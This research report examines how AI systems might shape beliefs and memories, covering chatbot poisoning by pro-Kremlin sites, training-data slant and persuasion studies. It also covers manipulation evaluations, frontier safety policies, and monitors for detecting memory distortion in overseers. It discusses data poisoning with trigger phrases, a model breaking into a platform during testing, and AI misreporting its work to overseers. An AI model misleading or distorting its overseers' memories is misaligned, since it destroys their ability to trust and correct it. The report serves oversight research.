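Schroeder and Lutscher's team also describe how a claim's origin can get lost as it spreads. Only about 36% of people in the African region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used news source in the 38 African countries surveyed. A claim that a journalist sees online may reach listeners through a talk show, without the cues that might have revealed that a machine produced it. An online correction may never reach those listeners. But relying on journalists to pass claims on also limits the threat, because they can decline to do so.

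### False material planted for chatbots

False material on the web could reach chatbots at two points. Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, and many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question, a step called retrieval.

The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *InfoOps Bench* (2026). The sites mainly copy material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

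Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a falsehood. About a third of the other answers citing a Pravda site presented its claims as "conflicting reports", which is milder but still gives them some credibility. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

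Nearly all the citations came in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, topics on which little reliable information exists, rather than successful manipulation of the chatbots. These explanations probably don't compete, because flooding the web should work best where nobody else has written anything, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. Their more useful finding is that people who ask ordinary questions would rarely see this material. However, the study used 13 questions and chatbots from spring 2025, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

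A developer can block a website from search results but can't easily remove its content from a model already trained on it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny fraction of the roughly two billion items in each monthly release.

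A page can be in the archive without a model having learned from it. Meta's Llama 3.1 completed a Russian state media article almost word for word when given the opening sentence, and the archive had captured that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce text from another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab could not properly test Pravda because the model's training data ended before most of the network's articles appeared. DFRLab also cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a large model. Those documents trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from changing their answers about a war that many other pages describe.

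In small demonstrations, people have easily gotten chatbots to repeat false claims. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania, and Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots went on to suggest it to users. Nobody else had written about the disease, so it was a deliberate data void. BBC journalist Thomas Germain similarly got chatbots to repeat an invented boast about eating hot dogs. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain points out that a search engine shows the page a claim came from, so readers can see that the person boasting wrote it. Chatbots only sometimes provide a link.

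This resembles source amnesia, except that the chatbot left out the source, so readers never knew it and can't have forgotten it. It is ordinary deception, which the chatbot passes on without detecting it. Memory plays a part if readers later see the claim again, perhaps from a second chatbot that relied on the same page, and find it familiar.

### The same account for everyone

A widely used assistant could distort memories as well as beliefs. If millions of people watched a televised debate and then asked the same assistant what the candidates had said, a false summary could produce the misinformation effect in many of them at once. Lying to them about events they had not witnessed would be ordinary deception, and repetition would make the assistant's account more familiar. These are predictions from laboratory studies, because research on large audiences has examined what assistants say,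 not what users later remember.

That research does show that assistants can share a slant nobody deliberately gave them. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in an open training collection matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. They then further trained an older open model, Llama-2-13b, on this kind of text. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

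Commercial models show a similar pattern. Human judges rated their answers about China's leaders and institutions as more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of comparisons. Models also tended to give more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. These comparisons are correlational, because texts in two languages differ in many ways besides state control. The training experiment is better evidence of cause, but it used a far weaker model than people use today.

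The balance of available text can also shift by accident. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that among state media pages in English web collections, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, though state media of every kind made up only 0.19% of all pages by then. The last jump happened mainly because independent public broadcasters blocked the programs that collect pages. This protected their work from AI companies but may have given government-controlled outlets more influence. The shift matters most in languages with little text online, such as Uyghur, where state media supply 17.8% of pages. Li and colleagues also found that when models retrieved a country's state media, their answers on territorial disputes moved toward that country's claims.

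A change to one assistant's instructions can reach all its users even faster. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. Users noticed quickly because the answers were out of place. They would probably have taken longer to notice one false detail in an otherwise sensible answer.

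### How long AI persuasion lasts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, provided the first strong evidence that a short conversation with a model can change beliefs for months. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and essentially all of that reduction remained two months later.

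The effect faded in a much larger study of political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political issues. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial change in their opinions remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

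The topics may explain the difference. Believers in a conspiracy theory may rarely hear a detailed answer to their own evidence, whereas people with a view on taxes or immigration soon go back to hearing both sides. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

Models can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. A further conversation correcting the false claims reversed the new beliefs.

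A belief can last without any memory error. Someone who heard a good argument in March and still accepts it in May may remember it well. They may also have forgotten the details and kept a conclusion that was reasonable when they drew it, as people do with most of what they learned at school.

Partial fading is just as hard to interpret. If 40% of the average change remains after a month, everyone may have kept 40% of their change, or 40% of people may have kept all of theirs. Either way, the influence weakened over time, whereas the threat described here requires forgetting to strengthen it, or at least to remove people's reasons for doubt. Better evidence would be a distrusted message that gained influence over the month, or a belief that weakened once people reread the conversation and saw who had made the claim. The main persistence results measure how strongly people held a view, which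 can't distinguish these cases from an argument that simply worked.

### Can people hallucinate with a chatbot?

Persuasion experiments treat the chatbot as a speaker and the user as its audience. The philosopher Lucy Osler thinks this leaves out the ways a chatbot and its user build a false belief together. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can take place partly in the tools people use. The standard example is Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. Osler argues that if someone relies on a chatbot in this way to recall and make sense of their own life, the chatbot's errors become errors in their remembering.

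Unlike a notebook, a chatbot responds to its user. Osler describes chatbots as tools for thinking that also seem like companions who share the user's view of the world. When a user states a false belief, the chatbot can appear to agree and add detail. The University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* describes this as people hallucinating "with" AI. One of Osler's examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after he told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin and it responded with approval.

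The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have long objected to the underlying theory, arguing that a tool can affect someone's thinking without becoming part of it. But a chatbot that distorts a person's memories does harm whether or not it counts as part of their mind.

Cause is harder to establish. Nobody can tell what Chail would have done without the chatbot. People who are already developing delusions may seek out a companion that agrees with them. Friends, diaries and online forums can also sustain a false story. Osler explains how such beliefs could grow but does not estimate how often they do. Researchers could test whether agreeable chatbots distort memory by having people discuss recorded events for several weeks with an agreeable chatbot, with a neutral one or not at all, then comparing their memories with the recordings.

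Even if Osler is right, the argument applies better to individuals than to the public. As with sycophancy, different users would end up with different false beliefs, so the chatbot would have to give everyone the same content to shift what the public believes.

### Reasons to doubt a mass effect

Most people see very little outright false news. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019), Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues found that 1% of the users they studied accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian accounts. The people who saw most of the Russian material were strong Republicans, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and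 changes in attitudes or voting.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that false stories were already plentiful before chatbots could write them, and that their influence is limited by how many people want to read them. On this view, using AI to produce ten times as many would mostly add stories that few people read. This seems right about websites and fake accounts, and it fits the poor reception of the Iranian comments.

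Effects measured in experiments also tend to shrink in real campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on contact such as canvassing and mailings, and its best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice was zero. Voters in a general election already know which party they support and hear from both sides, while a chatbot user in a study spends several minutes with one source, often on an issue they had barely considered.

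Repetition may keep its effect on belief outside the laboratory better than arguments do. Fazio, Pillai and Patel (2022), in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, sent people trivia statements by text message over about two weeks, and repeated statements still seemed truer. But trivia is not contested, whereas a political claim that someone hears five times may compete with five reports that contradict it, and those reports would become familiar too. This competition is less effective against a claim when the rebuttals repeat it, or when it is too obscure for anyone to rebut.

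### When many people ask the same assistant

Much of this reassurance comes from a world where people choose what to read from many sources. If an assistant that people use for recipes, homework and news made false claims, those claims would also reach people who never visit dubious websites, not just the 1% who go looking for them.

Shared reliance also stops errors from cancelling out. Suppose the public follows *n* equally popular sources, each with some random slant on a question. If the slants have a standard deviation of *σ* and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the average slant is

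*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

With 100 independent sources and a *σ* of 10 points, the average slant would typically be about 1 point. It would be about 7 points if the sources all drew on similar models, so that *ρ* was 0.5, and the full 10 if everyone followed one assistant. If the same model helped to write 100 news sites, the public could therefore have something close to a single source. A deliberate slant would be worse than these figures suggest, because whoever controlled the assistant could choose its direction.

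Small effects then matter. If an assistant discussed a referendum with 50 million voters and changed the minds of 1% of them in the same direction, it would move 500,000 votes. If only 40% of that change lasted a month, it would still move 200,000, which could decide a close vote. But the calculation assumes that voters would ask about the referendum and that the 1% effect would persist during a real campaign.

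A plain falsehood told to millions is likely to be caught, because anyone can ask the assistant the same question, including journalists, experts and rival companies. A one-sided choice of true facts would be harder to catch, as would a falsehood told only to certain users. Conversations with the assistant are private, so opponents can't reply to claims that they don't see.

People would also gain less from comparing notes because, like reviewers who have all read the same summary, they might share the same errors. Neighbours who watched the same debate, for example, could no longer count on correcting each other's memories of it.

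## What present tests for AI manipulation measure

AI developers already test whether their models can manipulate people. Google DeepMind published one of the most detailed tests in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues measured how far people changed their minds during a conversation with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Influence through memory often takes longer than a conversation, and someone reading the transcript may not recognize it as manipulation.

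### Opinions before and after a conversation

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, of whom 3,590 were in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Each country had one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health. People in the policy studies considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works fast but often leaves people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

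Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read six cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject with the model for at least five exchanges, without knowing it had instructions to win them over to one side. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques with half of this second group. With the other half, they gave it only the covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Everyone then gave their opinion again.

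| Outcome in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues | Read cards | Model with only a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |

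The switching figures cover people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model. The other figures cover people who began neutral or on the same side, and count those who moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Conversation had a large effect on investment choices, a moderate one on policy views and a mixed one on health. The model given only a covert goal strengthened fewer health preferences than the cards did. This may be because Gemini's safeguards on health made it stick closely to its instructions, and participants did find it less helpful and more repetitive on this subject. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing because they were made to look like reviews from a focus group.

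Participants could also act on their opinions, though some of these actions would cost them part of their bonus. On policy, 40% of those who talked to the model told to manipulate agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. The difference in donations was not significant. In the finance studies, 62% staked bonus money on their chosen investments, compared with 52% after reading cards. Neither version of the model significantly changed what people did about the supplements.

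A participant who switched sides may have heard a good argument, so the researchers describe these results as persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. In finance, part of that added effect may have come from participants understanding the funds better, since they could ask the model questions.

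Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to make commitments, but fewer strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons include the people who read cards, so they may reflect how people in each country respond to such studies in general. They don't establish that the model manipulates people better in one country than in another.

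### Searching replies for manipulation

To measure how often the model tried to manipulate people, the researchers had a second language model search the first one's replies in the policy conversations for eight cues. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning a group of people, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt the sources around them, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception.

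At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Even the lower rate could affect many people, because each received at least five replies. If cues occurred at random, the share of five-reply conversations containing at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 0.37.

The share would be lower if the cues clustered in a few conversations, and higher if the conversations were longer.

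Both versions of the model had a covert goal, so these rates do not show how often it would manipulate people in ordinary use. The researchers also simulated conversations in which a language model played the participant. When they asked Gemini only to help this simulated person decide, cues appeared in 1.9% of replies. The rate was 22.3% when Gemini had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate. The last two rates are each more than twice the corresponding rate with real people, so a test that relied on simulated users could misjudge how a model treats human ones.

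Using more cues did not reliably make the model more successful. In the policy studies, the share of replies with cues more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate, but none of the four outcomes (switching sides, strengthening a view, signing a petition and donating) changed significantly. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may, for example, have appealed to fear more often when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

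In the health studies, however, the model told to manipulate changed significantly more beliefs than the one with only a covert goal. The researchers did not count cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether cues caused the difference.

The automatic search's accuracy is also uncertain in borderline cases. On clear examples, it agreed with expert labels 94.8% of the time. The researchers also tested it on harder replies, chosen because an earlier version of the search had flagged them. On these, it agreed with ordinary human raters 57.3% of the time, and the raters found no cue in about 30% of the replies it flagged. But the raters may not be a reliable standard. In a small sample, experts agreed only slightly with the automatic search (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and no more than chance with the ordinary raters (−0.05).

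The harder replies had all been flagged before, so this check could not measure how often the search missed subtle manipulation in replies that had seemed harmless, which are the ones that matter most for influence through memory.

### What a single session can miss

None of the nine studies tested participants again on a later day. Each session ended with a debriefing, in which participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory comprehension quiz. This protected them from leaving with false beliefs, but a follow-up test would have partly measured how well the debriefing worked.

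Measuring opinions immediately can overstate or understate lasting influence. Most of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions in Britain faded within a month. The distrusted articles in Hovland and Weiss's experiment would have looked fairly harmless on the first day, but they gained influence later.

The studies also measured what people preferred, not what they remembered. Before choosing a sleeping tablet, for instance, participants read that 30% of one tablet's users felt groggy the next morning. A preference score can't show whether someone who came to prefer that tablet decided that falling asleep quickly was worth the grogginess or misremembered the figure as 10%. The researchers could have checked participants' memory by asking them to recall the figure after the conversation and comparing their answers with the original text.

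A false statement in neutral language can also cause memory errors without containing any of the eight cues. The AI summaries that Sim and colleagues altered named the wrong road sign without threats, flattery or urgency. A search for manipulative language would not flag such a sentence, and only someone who compared it with the original footage could tell that it was false.

The cue most closely related to memory is inducing doubt in a person's own perception. Its definition includes questioning the person's recollection of events, as in gaslighting, so it would probably cover how the chatbot in the robbery experiment challenged witnesses who resisted its false details. It would not cover how the chatbot confirmed witnesses' mistakes, because people who are told they are right have no reason to doubt their memory. None of the eight cues would cover a summary that reminds an overseer only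 of a system's successes.

The researchers also could not test repetition across sessions, because each person had only one conversation. They did ask participants whether the chatbot kept making the same points. Agreement was highest for health, averaging about 4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2 for policy. The model was also least effective on health, but this is weak evidence that repetition across sessions would be harmless or counterproductive. Hearing one argument several times in ten minutes is tedious and easy to notice, while reading a claim once a week may be neither.

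The opening question may even weaken the effect of repetition, just as judging a claim's truth early on does. Participants in these studies rated only the general issue, not each claim the model later made, but being asked their opinion may still have made them more critical than they would be in everyday use.

These limits also apply to the manipulation results in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which come from the method that Akbulut and colleagues describe. Other developers' model cards include measures that relate to memory only indirectly. Anthropic's scores for false claims of completion, for example, could show that a model gives its overseers false accounts of its work, but not what the overseers remember a month later.

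### How rules and companies define manipulation

Laws and company policies influence which effects developers look for. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its process, so deliberately exploiting memory errors would count as manipulation even if it did no further harm, but a model's unintentional error would not.

European rules depend more on the outcome. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. One false detail in a meeting summary would rarely do that much harm. A series of them might, if they led an overseer to approve a dangerous system, but someone would have to show that the resulting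 memory errors contributed to the approval. Researchers did not find that kind of link in the jury experiments.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. It defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. This definition is broad enough to include a campaign that worked through repetition or forgotten sources. OpenAI sets levels of concern for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. The company describes its approach as exploratory, and argues that monitoring models after release may suit this risk better than testing them beforehand.

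That argument is somewhat persuasive for memory, because effects that take weeks to develop are hard to measure before a release. But monitoring for influence operations tracks what accounts do with a model, which reveals little about what their readers remember.

According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the first version of OpenAI's main safety policy tracked persuasion, with a "Critical" level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the policy. OpenAI now tracks a risk there only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

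Influence through memory is unlikely to meet several of these criteria. It is slow, people can often correct it by checking the record, and it has no established test. OpenAI instead addresses persuasion through its usage policies, its investigations of misuse and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Mowshowitz found the company's reasons for the change unconvincing. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider problem for society and regulators. The company updated the Model Spec in autumn 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

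The *Preparedness Framework* is also due to change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August, after an unreleased model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, appeared to reach a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing framework in September. The company's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, which suits a break-in better than a series of reports that each look harmless on their own.

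Google DeepMind, by contrast, added manipulation to its safety policy in September 2025. Version 3.1 of the policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets what the company calls an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The threshold does not specify how the model must change beliefs, so changing them through memory would count. It also covers change "over the course of interactions with the model", which could include months of use. Yet the study that Google DeepMind (2026) presents alongside this threshold measured a single conversation.

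Google DeepMind classes harmful manipulation as misuse. A misaligned model that distorted its own overseers' memories would fall under a different part of its policy, which covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control. OpenAI makes a similar division. Its *Preparedness Framework* lists "Undermining Safeguards", which includes deception, among the abilities it is still researching. If OpenAI finds this ability in a model that is also highly capable in a tracked area, such as hacking, it has to show that its safeguards would still work to justify releasing the model.

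Both policies could therefore cover the manipulation of overseers' memories, but neither lists it as something to test for. OpenAI's requirement applies only to abilities the company has discovered, and the company is unlikely to discover this one unless someone compares what overseers remember with the record.

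## Monitoring that would detect manipulation through memory

Comparing what overseers remember with the record would reveal their memory errors, but it wouldn't show whether those errors changed what they believe. Someone can misremember a test result and still trust a system for other, good reasons. To find out whether a system influenced a belief through memory, researchers would need to measure the belief more than once, along with what people remember about its source and the reasons for it.

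### How the two kinds of influence differ in the data

| What researchers would measure | Argument-based persuasion | Memory-based manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief over several weeks | Tends to fade as people forget the argument | Holds steady or grows |
| Memory of the reasons and the source | People who still hold the belief can often explain it | Fades while the belief remains |
| Belief after people reread the record and see who made the claim | Changes little | Falls toward the level of people who never met the claim |

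The first two rows can mislead because changes in opinion produced by a chatbot's arguments usually fade, and the effect of repetition on belief fades too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the changes produced by argument faded within a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), only 14% of the change remained after five to ten months.

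In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), conversations with an AI tutor at first corrected students' misconceptions better than a textbook did, but much of that advantage had gone two months later. The tutor's explanations may have persuaded students mainly because they were easy to take in, or the effect of any single lesson may fade. We can't tell which by measuring only what students believe. People who keep a belief but forget the reasons for it have not necessarily been manipulated, because people also forget the details of sound audits.

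The last row is more informative, provided that researchers also ask a comparison group who saw the original record but never the model's account. Rereading can change this group's beliefs as well, for example by reminding them of failures they had forgotten. If *E* is the exposed group's average confidence in a claim and *C* is the comparison group's, then

part due to memory = (*E* before rereading − *E* after) − (*C* before − *C* after).

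Suppose that after rereading, the exposed group's confidence falls from 74% to 58%, while the comparison group's falls from 55% to 52%. Memory would then account for 13 percentage points (16 − 3) of the original 19-point gap between the groups. The remaining 6 points could come from an argument that people still accept, or from the continued influence effect.

Researchers should also ask people separately what they remember and what they think happened. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Oeberst and colleagues in which highly suggestive interviews led 56% of participants to report a false childhood memory. After the researchers explained how such memories arise, only 23% still reported one, but about 60% accepted that the event had happened. People can also keep a memory after they stop believing it. The psychologist Jean Piaget still vividly remembered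 a kidnapping attempt after learning that his nanny had invented it. Greene and colleagues cite evidence that belief affects behaviour more than memory does, so an overseer who still pictures a false event but knows it never happened is probably less of a concern.

Several monitors could detect parts of this pattern. Researchers have tried some of them, mostly outside AI oversight. The rest are proposals based on the psychology of memory.

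| Monitor | What it could detect | Whether anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing recollections with the record | The misinformation effect | Yes, in experiments on witnesses |
| Source tests | Source amnesia and source confusion | Yes, in experiments lasting up to a week |
| Delayed tests with an unexposed group | Errors and beliefs that last or grow | Yes, in experiments and during ordinary chatbot use |
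| Counting repeated unsupported claims | Conditions that produce the illusory truth effect | No, this is a proposal |
| Checking summaries against originals | False details and omissions | Yes, in medicine, but checking for one-sidedness is a proposal |
| Giving some reviewers only the record | The total influence of summaries on decisions | No, this is a proposal with a partial precedent in medicine |

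### Comparing recollections with the record

Before an important decision, overseers could write down what they remember of a system's past work, such as whether it asked permission before deleting a database. A colleague would then compare their notes with a log of the system's actions. The software around the model should write this log and store it where the model can't change it, because a log the model controls is no more reliable than the model's own reports.

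Chan and colleagues used the same method in their robbery experiment, with the security video as the record. Even their control group accepted some false details, so a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that anyone influenced the witness. Comparing the overseer's recollection with both the log and the model's account is more informative. An error that also appears in the model's account is more likely to have come from it than one that doesn't.

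The questions can plant errors of their own, so the first should be open, such as "What happened during Monday's run?" Later questions should mix true and false details and allow people to answer that they don't remember. Leaving the model's version out of the answer options, as in McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test, would help separate memory errors from answers people give because they trust the model.

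This monitor takes each overseer a few minutes, and someone also needs time to work out the right answers from the log. It works only for questions that can be answered from the log, so it can't check an overseer's general impression of the system.

### Asking people where a belief came from

In a source test, overseers read a list of claims and say where they came across each one. The options might be the log, the model's summary, a colleague, their own reasoning and "never seen". Some of the claims should be new, because people often think they recognise things they have never seen. Analysts must also allow for lucky guesses, as Metzger and colleagues did with their processing tree model.

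Asking people how well they remember sources would not be an adequate substitute for testing them. A week after working with a chatbot, participants in the study by Zindulka and colleagues correctly identified the source of an idea 65.8% of the time, and overestimated their accuracy by 12%. Each participant received £23 for an average of 107 minutes, of which the memory session took about 33. Overseers would need only that session, because they have already read the material.

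Overseers can pass a source test and still be vulnerable, since people who can name a source don't always think of it when they make a decision. It would therefore be useful to know which sources influenced their decisions, but people's own reports of this are unreliable.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 Americans consider four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as purchases for a friend. Participants rated each product after seeing its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and a final time after reading whichever they had not yet seen. The change in rating after each source measured that source's influence. When participants ranked the sources by how helpful they had been, they put the AI summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but the summary had moved their ratings more than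 the reviews had in about 27% to 28% of cases.

The researchers had not planned this comparison, and helpfulness is not quite the same as influence, since someone might reasonably call a summary unhelpful even though it changed their mind. The summaries were also more one-sided than real ones because the researchers had edited them to be entirely positive or entirely negative. Participants did have some insight, since they tended to rank a source higher when it had influenced them more, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

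Overseers who report that they pay little attention to a model's summaries may therefore be sincere but wrong. Recording their judgments before and after they read a summary, as Wang and colleagues did, would provide better evidence of its immediate influence, but would not show whether that influence lasts.

### Delayed tests with an unexposed group

Many studies of AI manipulation end too early to measure lasting effects. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which tested 1,035 people, did not measure whether changes in belief lasted for hours, days or weeks. Longer studies are feasible, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes new ratings from 2,782 people at least five months after their conversations.

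A delayed test needs a comparison group that was never exposed to the claim, because memory gets worse without anyone's influence. In the robbery experiment, false memories in the control group nearly doubled within a week. Testing only the generative chatbot group would not have shown how many of its errors came from ordinary forgetting and guessing.

The closest thing to a full trial of this monitor, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), looked for changes in opinion rather than memory. The researchers built a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks, and after four weeks they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came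 up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Seven weekly surveys detected no effect and no clear growth over time. The effect was 0.099 among people who had discussed a relevant subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so within a week. This looks more like fading than a sleeper effect. However, people's own behaviour determined who was in these groups, so the comparison does not establish a cause.

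These results are evidence against a large, gradual effect on public opinion, but they are weaker evidence about overseers. Four in ten users in the hidden persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned, which means few people saw the same claim many times. The chatbot also argued for or against a policy instead of giving a false account of something the user had seen.

On average, users of the modified chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade them, by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. A difference that small can show up across two thousand people's answers but not in one person's. Regular user surveys could therefore provide a cheap warning, even though individuals are poor judges of what has influenced them.

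### How many people a test needs

Small groups can detect only large effects. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, in either direction, and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To compare error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group then needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent observations. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. For the same-day difference between Chan and colleagues' control and generative chatbot groups, this gives

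7.84 × (0.096 + 0.231) / 0.256² ≈ 39.2,

or 40 after rounding up.

| Rise in false memories | Independent observations needed per group |
|---|---|
| From 10.8% to 36.4% (Chan and colleagues, same day) | about 40 |
| From 20.4% to 36.8% (Chan and colleagues, a week later) | about 115 |
| From 20% to 35% | about 135 |
| From 20% to 22% | about 6,500 |

The delayed test needs almost three times as many observations as the immediate one, mainly because the control group made more errors by then, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of observations needed. A company with a few dozen reviewers could detect an effect as large as the one in the robbery experiment, but only a service with thousands of participating users could detect a rise of two points.

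Five answers from one person are worth less than one answer from each of five people. Someone who paid little attention to the video, or who trusts the chatbot, will probably get several answers wrong, so their second answer adds less information than a stranger's would. If each of *N* people answers *m* questions and two answers from the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, the answers are worth

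*N* × *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent observations. With five questions, the divisor ranges from 1 if a person's answers are unrelated to 5 if they are always the same.

A rough estimate from Chan and colleagues' published figures is that the number of false memories per person had a variance about 1.6 times as large in the control group, and 1.3 times as large in the generative chatbot group, as independent answers would have produced. The 250 answers in each group therefore carried about as much information as 155 independent answers in the control group and 190 in the chatbot group. At the control group's ratio, a test that needs 40 independent observations needs 64 answers, which would take 13 people answering five questions each rather than eight.

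Overseers are less independent than participants in an experiment, because colleagues who discuss a report may come to share an error. This further lowers the value of their answers. If every question concerns the same incident, the result may also depend on something peculiar to that incident, no matter how many people answer.

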